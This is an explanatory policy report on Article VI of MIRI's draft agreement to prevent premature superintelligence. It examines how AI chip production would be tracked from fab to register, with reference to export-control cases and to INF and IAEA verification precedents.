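# AI chip production monitoring in MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence

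## What Article VI requires

Article VI of a draft international agreement would put AI chip production under international monitoring. An AI chip is a processor designed mainly to train or run AI models, or one that can be effectively repurposed for that work. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the draft and published it in November 2025. No state has adopted it, and they concede that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

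*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do so safely, which might take decades. Its working definition of superintelligence is an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement through two bodies. The Executive Council, which at first would include only those two countries, would set policy, and the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate the monitoring.

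The central restriction is on training, the process that produces an AI model. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

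Outsiders cannot easily measure how much computation another country performs, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues monitors AI chips instead. These chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier training needs thousands of them. The draft requires parties to locate existing chips and gather them into declared facilities (Article V), track new chips as factories make them (Article VI), and verify what all these chips do (Article VII). Tracking only new chips would not be enough, even if they soon far outnumbered existing ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

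The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 processor, which the draft sets at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Any set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one place or networked, is a "covered chip cluster" and must be housed in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, a training run on them would reach the monitored level in about a week and the banned level in two years.

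### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip passes through several factories, often with different owners. It starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. In a factory called a fab, machines lay films of material on the wafer, print a circuit pattern with light, etch away the unwanted parts, and repeat the cycle many times. Printing the finest patterns requires an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. A saw cuts it into separate logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the AI chip's calculations.

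The logic die needs fast memory close by. Memory manufacturers supply this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin memory dies stacked and wired together vertically. A packaging plant then mounts the logic die and several HBM stacks side by side on a common base, so that data can move between them quickly. Engineers test the dies before packaging and the whole chip afterward. A server manufacturer then fits the chips onto boards, adds power, cooling and networking, and ships the servers to a data center.

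### From fabrication to installation

Paragraph 1 of Article VI requires the CTB to coordinate monitoring of plants that make AI chips or potentially could, and of the key inputs to production. The aim is to track every new AI chip from the start until it is installed in a declared cluster, and to prevent a hidden second supply chain from developing. Monitoring begins at fabrication and covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, then sale, transfer and installation. If it covered only finished chips, it would miss loose dies and memory stacks on their way to an undeclared packaging plant.

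Read literally, Article VI requires every new AI chip to go to a declared cluster, which goes further than the rest of the draft. Article V lets people keep AI chips outside declared facilities as long as they hold too few to form a covered cluster, and it requires governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and aggregation. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of all such chips but decided against it. Article V would allow a university lab to buy four new accelerators, but Article VI provides no clear way for the lab to get them, though an annex would presumably create one.

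Under paragraph 2, production of AI chips halts at any plant where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place, and resumes once the CTB declares the arrangements acceptable. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 says that the facilities must be monitored or shut down. Delay therefore hurts the plant and its government, since a state that negotiated for a year over inspectors' access would lose a year of output.

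Paragraph 3 ends the monitoring duty once an owner has satisfactorily closed a monitored plant or converted it to other work. The CTB coordinates oversight of the closure or conversion.

### Trade in chips and in the machines that make them

Paragraphs 4 to 6 govern sales and transfers. They sort goods by type and buyers by whether they belong to the agreement.

| Goods | Within or between parties | To non-parties |
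|---|---|---|
| AI chips | CTB tracks each transfer and normally approves it | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption of approval; the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted under Article VI | Only with CTB authorization and tracking |

"Advanced" chips include any made with a process at least as fine as the 28-nanometer generation, which entered volume production around 2011. This covers ordinary phone and laptop processors, so a country that stayed outside the agreement would need the CTB's permission to import many of the chips its consumer electronics industry uses.

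Article VI treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips because the equipment lasts longer. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, so a sale that turns out badly does limited harm. A production line can keep making chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry with other members' machines, and then leaves. The council must therefore weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement.

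Members accept the risks of chip production and large chip holdings only where inspectors can monitor them, which they could not do in non-party states. Refusing to accept these risks in non-party states also encourages countries to join, since a country would have to be a member to make or own AI chips without provoking a response from other states. The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on the same incentive when it argues that the agreement could succeed without every country in it, provided that the members control advanced chips, fabs and cloud access. The draft would still let customers in non-party states rent chips in member states under monitoring, though it mentions a ban on such rentals as a possible later step.

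The table's boundary between the unrestricted and strictest categories looks hard to enforce. The draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment by its use, as machines that fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, but fabs use many of the same processes to make smartphone chips. A lithography machine sold to a smartphone-chip plant would seem to be unrestricted on delivery and then fall in the strictest category as soon as the plant took an order for AI chips. The draft leaves a fuller equipment list to an annex. Unless that list classified machines by what they can do, buyers could obtain equipment for smartphone chips and then use it to make AI chips.

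### Who could block what

Scher and colleagues do not spell out the consequences of the voting rules, so what follows is inferred from the text. All proactive decisions of the Executive Council need consensus, and the equipment rule applies to transfers within a party as well as between parties. An American toolmaker could therefore not deliver an etching machine to an American AI-chip fab unless China agreed, and the United States could likewise stop a Chinese toolmaker from supplying a Chinese fab. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined, a Dutch machine bound for a Korean plant would need American and Chinese consent, though neither the Dutch nor the South Korean government would have a vote.

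The only ground for refusal in the text is the risk of diversion or withdrawal, and a rival will rarely judge that risk to be zero. Because machines wear out, repeated refusals would shrink a country's chip industry year by year if "transfer" includes replacements, even if nobody ordered a closure. Some supporters of the agreement might welcome that, but it would be a lot to ask of two governments that treat chipmaking as a matter of national security. This may well be the hardest clause in Article VI to negotiate.

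The United States and China must both approve an equipment sale before it can go ahead. A chip sale needs only the CTB's approval, but either country can still block it because each council member can veto any CTB decision.

The United States or China could keep the other's plant idle under paragraph 2 by vetoing the CTB's declaration that monitoring is acceptable. But the CTB would presumably also decide which plants are "potentially producing" AI chips, and a veto there could keep a plant from being monitored at all. China could veto a finding that a Chinese fab belongs under monitoring, and the United States could do the same for a fab in Arizona. The draft has no tiebreaker for such a case.

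### Limits on yearly output

Paragraph 7 lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips members produce each year. The limit would allow them to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to prevent breakout, an attempt by a state to build superintelligence before others can stop it.

Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips a state holds when it quits the agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the ban begins. On the same assumptions, the time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so a cluster of 100,000 would need under three hours, and in about 12 days it could finish a run a hundred times larger. As the drafters admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so nobody can say how low a cap would have to be, and the draft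 proposes no figure. The drafters estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, but they accept a shorter warning time to keep the benefits of existing AI.

A cap on chip production requires consensus, so there can be none until the United States and China both want one. A cap would also only partly address paragraph 7's stated concern, "excess chip production capacity", because it would limit output but leave capacity in place. A fab that had run at half speed under a cap could run at full speed once its government left the agreement. The cap would limit the stock of chips a country has when it leaves, but only the equipment rule limits what its fabs can add afterward.

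The cap and the equipment rule are safeguards against a state that leaves the agreement and keeps its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. In principle neither safeguard should matter much, because Article XV requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable those clusters and that equipment within that time.

### Which chips count

To apply Article VI, monitors must be able to tell AI chips from other chips. The draft defines AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", including graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processors (TPUs), neural processing units (NPUs) and other accelerators. It says the term may also include hardware that people can effectively repurpose.

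A data-center accelerator such as the H100 is the easy case, since it meets every part of the definition.

Gaming GPUs are hard to classify. They are built mainly for graphics, which should exclude them, but the definition names GPUs without qualification, and people do run AI models on gaming cards, so the repurposing clause applies too. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that gaming GPUs were not the target and pointed to the cost of a cluster large enough to count. MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so someone would need roughly 50 to 160 such machines to reach the cluster threshold.

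A phone processor as a whole is a general-purpose chip, but modern ones contain a neural processing unit (NPU) on the same piece of silicon, and the definition lists NPUs by name. The draft's performance score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, while a phone chip that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second would score 35 × 8 = 280. It would take about 900 of these phone chips to reach the cluster threshold, and they would make a poor training cluster because phones have no fast links between them.

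Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips. They therefore regulate by quantity, monitoring any set of chips that could train or run AI and exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, however the chips are labeled. This rule works well in a data center but can't be applied in a fab, where the chips haven't yet been assembled into clusters. Monitors there have to decide chip by chip, or at least design by design, whether Article VI applies. Under a strict reading of the definition, they would have to track every gaming card, and perhaps every phone, until it reached a declared data center, while a loose reading would encourage manufacturers to sell AI hardware under another name.

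The drafters give two assessments of how hard this sorting would be. Their notes on the article call AI chips "easily differentiated" from other products of the same fabs, at least for now, because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialized circuits for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. Their discussion of arms control precedents says chips are harder to monitor than missiles because a chip's outward characteristics reveal so little about its function. Both can be true, since an inspector with the design files would seldom confuse an H100 with a phone processor, but one who saw only sealed crates might not know which chips were inside.

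The HBM test also cannot be used at the fab, because a logic die has no HBM attached until it reaches the packaging plant. Inspectors at the fab would have to rely on the circuit design, which is among a chip company's most closely guarded secrets. The test would not catch gaming cards either, since they use a different kind of memory, and a designer willing to lose some performance could build an AI chip without HBM. Article VIII would slow such evasion somewhat, because it restricts research into better AI chips.

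The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definitions of AI chips, of the plants that produce them and of "relevant hardware" to an annex that has not been written. The CTB could revise the technical definitions later, subject again to a veto from either power.

### How the text has changed

Article VI exists in two versions. The older one is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Article VI has six paragraphs, with no provision for capping production and no consensus rule for equipment. Approval depends on the same assessment of diversion and withdrawal, but an international agency makes the decision. The notes on the article already contain the argument about short-lived chips and long-lasting factories,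 so the November paper tightened the rule without changing the reasoning.

The institutions changed more than Article VI did between the September and November drafts. In the September draft, the agency carries out the monitoring under a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council decides most questions by majority, so no single government could block an equipment sale or keep a rival's fab closed. The November draft introduced the mutual vetoes, rebuilt the agreement around the United States and China, and reduced the central body's role to coordinating what the parties do.

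A third publication of the paper does not change Article VI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it under the same title in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI on July 15, 2026, with the same training thresholds and the same three chip tasks. That version omits the appendices, which contain the text of Article VI, and Scher and colleagues refer readers to the full paper for that text.

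## How a chip would be tracked from fab to register

Earlier research on verifying AI agreements describes most of what Article VI's unwritten annex on monitoring methods would need.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early account of the whole chain. Its scheme would let governments check whether anyone had broken agreed rules on large training runs. Inspectors would pick some of an owner's AI chips at random and read stored records of what those chips had computed. An owner could defeat that check by keeping some chips off the list inspectors pick from, so the scheme also needs a complete record of who owns each chip, starting at the fab.

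### From wafer to owner

In Shavit's scheme, monitors count the output of production lines at the advanced fabs, perhaps with continuous video of key machines. The wafers are then cut into dies and packaged at a larger and more scattered set of plants, so each shipment of wafers or dies has to be secure and verifiable. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible. When the finished chip reaches its final owner, its unique ID goes into a "chip owner directory" that all the governments involved trust. Owners report later resales and damage. The random inspections also test the directory, since an owner who has sold a chip without reporting it can't show it to inspectors.

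A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who holds an item at each step. The last-holder rule gives companies a reason to keep this record honestly. A packaging plant that signs for 500 wafers but receives 498 is responsible for the missing two, so it will count before it signs. The rule is weaker when the sender and receiver answer to the same government and that government wants the chips, because both can sign for the same false number. Shavit therefore assigns the supply-chain work to an international consortium.

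A chip's identifier changes as it moves through production, so a custody record must link each identifier to the next. A fab engraves a number on each wafer, and testing produces a map of which dies on that wafer work. After sawing, each die is identified by its wafer number and its former position on the wafer, and manufacturers can also write an ID into tiny fuses on the die. The packaged chip gets a serial number, then goes into a server with a different serial number. If a plant doesn't record which wafer each die came from during sawing, monitors can still count dies, but they can no longer match a particular chip to its wafer.

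### Inspections at the fab

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, broke the task into separate measures and rated how feasible each would be. "High" means that they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means that some new technology is necessary, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. These are the measures that bear on production:

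| Measure | What it involves | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant registry | Key firms in the supply chain register their production plants with a central verifier | High | Under 1 year |
| Fab inspection and continuous monitoring | Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits confirm capacity and look for unauthorized output | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip identity | Each chip carries a unique identifier that is hard to copy | High | 1–3 years |
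| Chain of custody | Firms document every transfer and storage of components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Tracking of materials and parts | Intelligence agencies and an international body follow inputs, from raw materials to EUV machines | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Design review and chip testing | Inspectors evaluate designs and test randomly chosen chips | Medium | 1–4 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings, which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks.

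Inspectors could be inside the fabs within a year, but a working chain of custody might take three. Scher and Thiergart do not explain the gap, but a likely reason is that custody records have to match across many companies in several countries, while a camera only has to work at one site. Paragraph 2 of Article VI halts AI chip production wherever tracking is not yet in place. Applied strictly, that rule could idle the industry for one to three years. More likely, the CTB would start with a cruder method, such as sending inspectors along with the shipments.

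*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how fab inspections could work, as a hypothetical example and not a policy suggestion. The fab would report its stocks of AI chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors would search for undeclared machines, check the plant against its declared design, and look for signs of tampering or diversion. Instruments on the production line would supplement the visits, and monitors at the gates would watch for chips, machines and construction materials going in or out.

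*Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) relies more on surprise inspections. The series is about a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and prove, or limit, what the chip does. To protect that system, the paper proposes registering chips, data centers, fabs and some chip-making machines, and visiting all of them at random. At a fab, inspectors would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips, and that each registered machine was still in the right plant and on the right line.

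For plants that make the security processors, Aarne and Petrie also want cameras, resident monitors from each major bloc, background checks on staff, and tamper-evident packaging for anything that moves between plants. Testers would examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, testers would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could also take samples midway through production to confirm that chips contain any governance hardware the agreement requires.

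Sampling of this kind finds altered chips, but monitors have to count chips to detect missing ones, because a die that leaves the building before the sample is drawn can't be selected.

### The chip register

The chain of custody for a new chip would end in the chip register that Article V requires. Each party must submit the register within 120 days after the agreement takes effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type, quantity and connections of the AI chips in covered clusters, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available".

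Between updates, Article V also requires a government to give the CTB at least 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within its own borders. The CTB must approve the transfer first, and inspectors may watch it. For a shipment abroad, both governments settle the route, custody and receipt with the CTB. Since a new chip may move from fab to packager to server manufacturer to data center, it could need several approvals before anyone switches it on, at least if a bare die already counts as an AI chip. Companies plan shipments well ahead, so the notice periods need not add up to months of delay. But the paperwork would be heavy, and an annex would probably have to allow standing approvals for routine routes.

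The words "where available" create a weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against deliberate cheating. They prefer a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, or a "physical unclonable function", which uses tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. Many AI chips already have some version of this, though nobody knows how well it would resist a determined state. If chips were identified only by printed numbers, an owner could replace a working chip in a rack with a dead one carrying a copied number.

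Article V makes that swap harder by treating broken, defective and surplus AI chips as working ones until the CTB has certified their destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell their parts without the CTB's permission. An owner who follows these rules never builds up a private supply of dead chips.

The mismatch between Articles V and VI over small buyers also affects the register, which lists only covered clusters. When a university lab buys four accelerators, the custody record has no defined end. The CTB could record the sale and stop tracking the chips, but it would then not learn of a resale.

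Other proposals face the same difficulty. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they hold a small fraction of all chips. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, and suggest that distributors might have to document a random sample of sales to show that the buyers were ordinary consumers. Documenting sales this way would suit Article VI fairly well, because the record would end with a named buyer and a sale that monitors could look up.

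A purely national register would struggle most with resale abroad. Convergence Analysis, a research group that evaluated a possible American registration rule before the 2024 election, found that the US government could cover most of the market by working with two or three companies. But it found no precedent for the US requiring two foreign organizations to report a transfer between themselves, and it expected allies to object. Under the draft agreement, each member government would require its own companies to report transfers, which removes that objection among members.

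### What one percentage point of yield could hide

Suppose, for illustration, that a fab processes 10,000 wafers, each with 60 candidate dies, for a total of 600,000 dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. If the fab reports a yield of 70 percent when the true yield is 71 percent, its records list 6,000 working dies as scrap.

Sixty is a realistic number for a large AI chip. NVIDIA gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimeters, and a standard wafer is 300 millimeters across. A common estimate divides the wafer's area by the die's area *S*, then subtracts a term for the partial dies lost around the edge:

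π × 150² / *S* − π × 300 / √(2*S*) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 = 63.4

At 60 dies per wafer, a standard carrier of 25 wafers holds 1,500 candidate dies. One person can lift the carrier, so Baker's monitors at the gate would have to watch for boxes that small.

If someone turned each of the 6,000 dies into a chip with the capacity of an H100, the chips could together reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in just under two days. This follows Scher and colleagues in assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's top speed. At that speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, so 10^24 FLOP takes 16 × 730 = 11,680 chip-days, which is then divided among the 6,000 chips.

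The builders would also need servers, networking and about 8 megawatts of power, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Still, two days is much shorter than the 90 days between governments' updates to the register. If monitors relied on the register, they might not discover the loss until three months after the training run finished.

Inspectors at the fab probably could not estimate the expected yield to within one percentage point, as they would need to do to catch this. Yields differ from wafer to wafer and usually rise as a fab gains experience with a design. Whether a die counts as working is also partly a commercial judgment, because chip companies sell dies with some faulty sections switched off. The H100, for example, ships with 132 of its 144 processing blocks enabled. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with material that stays behind in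 pipes and filters.

Counts from other companies help more. An H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so 6,000 extra chips need 30,000 extra stacks, which come from a different manufacturer, often in a different country. If the hidden dies go to a declared packaging plant, that plant receives 6,000 more good dies than the fab reported and finishes more chips than the reported dies could produce. If they go to a secret plant, 30,000 memory stacks must also be diverted there. A fab can falsify its own yield, but it would need accomplices at the memory maker or the packager to make the other records match.

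This works only if those other records are precise. The 420,000 chips that the fab reports would use 2.1 million HBM stacks, and 30,000 stacks is about 1.4 percent of that. A packager might attribute a loss of that size to breakage, and comparing totals would then mean comparing two imprecise percentages.

The better check is to ask for the failed dies. A fab that reports a 70 percent yield claims to have 180,000 of them, but if it has diverted 6,000 good dies and reported them as failed, it has only 174,000 to show. Article V's rule on defective chips would require the fab to hand over all 180,000 if the rule covers bare dies, which the text leaves unclear. Inspectors could count the failed dies, retest a sample in case good ones were mixed in, and watch them being destroyed. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for failed security devices, which would go to a trusted facility. A small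 addition to the annex requiring these checks would solve much of the yield problem.

### The dies that reached Huawei

A real diversion took a simpler route. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei and found a logic die made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. US export controls had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US Commerce Department. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Government sources later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through intermediaries.

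The chips would still have reached Huawei if TSMC had accounted for every die on every wafer, because the deception was about the customer, not the yield. Shavit's rule would have extended the custody record past the fab. Sophgo would have been the last recorded holder, and an inspector who asked to see the chips would have found them missing. Instead, no one discovered the diversion until a private company opened a finished product.

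The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule requires fabs and packagers to presume that a logic chip from the 16-nanometer generation or finer is a restricted data-center AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if the US government has approved or authorized the chip's designer. Otherwise, the fab or an approved packager has to confirm that the finished chip contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The rule allows somewhat higher counts in later years for chips without HBM. If the designer is authorized, the fab must also collect information about the customer and report it to BIS.

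Article VI could use the same presumption. Monitors at a fab need a default for dies whose purpose is uncertain, and the American rule treats them as AI chips until someone shows otherwise. The rule still falls well short of a chain of custody. Under it, companies vet customers and describe chips, but they do not reconcile the counts of wafers, dies and finished chips, and nobody tracks the chips to a data center.

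Enforcement has also been in doubt. In June 2026, two senators asked for tighter rules to stop contract manufacturers from making AI chips for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). That August, Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a member of the House had called on the government to enforce the 2025 rule.

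The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that a BIS interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, narrows the ways fabs and packagers can overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorized. In South Korea, Lee (2026) reported in *US closes the "fast track" for AI chips routed through Southeast Asia* that the change sharply cuts back the quick route through approved packagers. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, which is close to what happened with Sophgo.

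Three days after the rule took effect, Morales (2026) noted in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that fabs can no longer take a customer's word for how powerful a design is. Designers have to prove that their chips comply, and TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in the meantime. The affected products include chips for phones, televisions and cars. Monitors under Article VI would also have to choose whether to release or hold back any die they could not identify, and the dies they held back would often be ordinary chips.

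## Precedents in arms control and export control

The first precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for the factory monitoring in Article VI is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side then had to check that the other had stopped making them.

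### Inspectors at the factory gate

A missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals, was hard to monitor. It had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters.

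Under the rules in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a Soviet missile plant and watch its gates around the clock, but they could not go in. Every vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through a single gate, and the Soviets had to declare what was in it. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle, and they let it go if it was too small or too light. If the Soviets declared that a large vehicle held no missile, inspectors could look inside. If it did hold one, they measured and imaged the canister from outside, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. Scher and colleagues write that the treaty did not allow inspectors inside the trucks, but its inspection protocol gave them the right to inspect the interior of large vehicles.

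Soviet inspectors did the same job at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Some 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors at first had only a tape measure and a measuring rod to check for cargo longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters.

Inspectors arrived at both plants about a month after the treaty took effect in June 1988, but the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk was not used until March 1990. That month the Soviets, who had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready, sent out three missile railcars without letting the Americans scan them. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both sides settled the procedures within weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Production continued throughout, whereas paragraph 2 of Article VI of MIRI's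 draft would require a plant in that position to stop making AI chips.

The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The gate monitoring ran for its full 13 years and ended on May 31, 2001, though an American team stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). After that, the parties relied on their own satellites and other intelligence. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia refused to let Americans inspect it, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018), and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

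Longer gate monitoring probably would not have prevented this, because it covered only one plant on each side, and the Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, was included because it assembled ballistic missiles. Article VI would close that gap by covering every plant that makes AI chips or could make them. This would be expensive, since monitoring Votkinsk alone required three dormitories, an office building and a permanent crew.

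The INF method also depended on size, since inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile. A box of wafers can be carried by hand, so monitors at a fab would have to check almost everything that left. Measuring the dies would not help much, because, as Scher and colleagues concede, a chip's function is hard to judge from outside. INF inspectors also only had to confirm that there were no new SS-20s, so finding a single one would have proved a violation. AI chips would remain legal, so monitors would have to count all of them and keep tracking them after they left the fab.

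The sequence of checks does carry over to chip production. A fab could declare each shipment, and monitors could weigh and count the sealed boxes, then open a few at random to compare the dies with a registered design.

### Accounting for nuclear material

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors go inside the plants they monitor, as chip inspectors would probably have to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker's 2023 study, describes the basic method. Governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure the material, compare it with the accounts, and check that each plant's layout matches its declared design. Between visits, cameras record what happens and seals show whether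 anyone has opened a container or used a machine. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities this way.

The agency also advises on designing plants so that they are easier and cheaper to inspect. This advice helps only if it comes early. Under an older rule, a government could submit a new plant's design as late as about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule requires the first information as soon as the government decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Article VI has no such deadline, and the annex could usefully adopt a similar one. A fab takes years to build, which is long enough to plan a single exit for wafers and fixed points for counting them.

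Nuclear material is easier to recognize than a chip. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, so inspectors can weigh a container and then assay the material, measuring its composition without relying on the label. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium as of June 13, 2025, and could break most of it down by level of enrichment. Weighing a box of dies would show roughly how much silicon it held, but not whether the dies were for AI.

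Chips are easier to monitor than uranium in other respects. Each chip is a separate object that can carry its own number, while uranium is often a gas or powder whose batches can't be told apart once mixed. Uranium's owner can also make it more dangerous after inspectors have measured it, by enriching it further, whereas a die's circuits are fixed when it leaves the fab. Fabs print each design from its own set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Inspectors who had examined a mask set would therefore know the design of every die printed from it, though they would still have to make sure that nobody swapped the masks.

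The IAEA's record is weaker for secret plants. Its original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules. Agreements called Additional Protocols now make it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, or of the INF system. That is encouraging, but only a few serious violations are known to have been attempted, and a program that is still hidden would not be counted.

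### What Baker thinks carries over

Baker focuses mainly on verifying how AI chips are used, through mechanisms built into the chips. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome.

One of these problems is secrecy. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, so data center owners might accept similar disclosure. But they would also need a way to let inspectors check chips without exposing data and software, and in 2023 Baker thought developing one still required research. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, as long as the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data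 centers.

Governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they feared nuclear war. When Baker wrote, most of them gave AI security much lower priority, and he expected them to tolerate less disruption unless that changed.

Baker also notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. He recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments can extend later. Scher and colleagues also offer a staged plan for their agreement, but Article VI as written covers the whole production chain at once, and none of the nuclear systems started with such broad coverage.

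### Centrifuge parts in Iran

A closer parallel, which Scher and colleagues do not cite under Article VI, comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The spinning part is a thin tube called a rotor, and some designs join rotor sections with flexible pieces called bellows. Neither part contains uranium when it is made, so ordinary nuclear accounting would not cover it. Inspectors had to monitor the manufacture of these precision components, which, like AI chips, become dangerous only when someone assembles enough of them.

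The 2015 Iran nuclear deal provided for 20 years of monitoring of centrifuge component production. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes continuous surveillance of both the workshops and the machines that made rotors and bellows, to check that Iran used those machines only for permitted work. The equivalent for chips would be to monitor the lithography and packaging machines as well as the dies.

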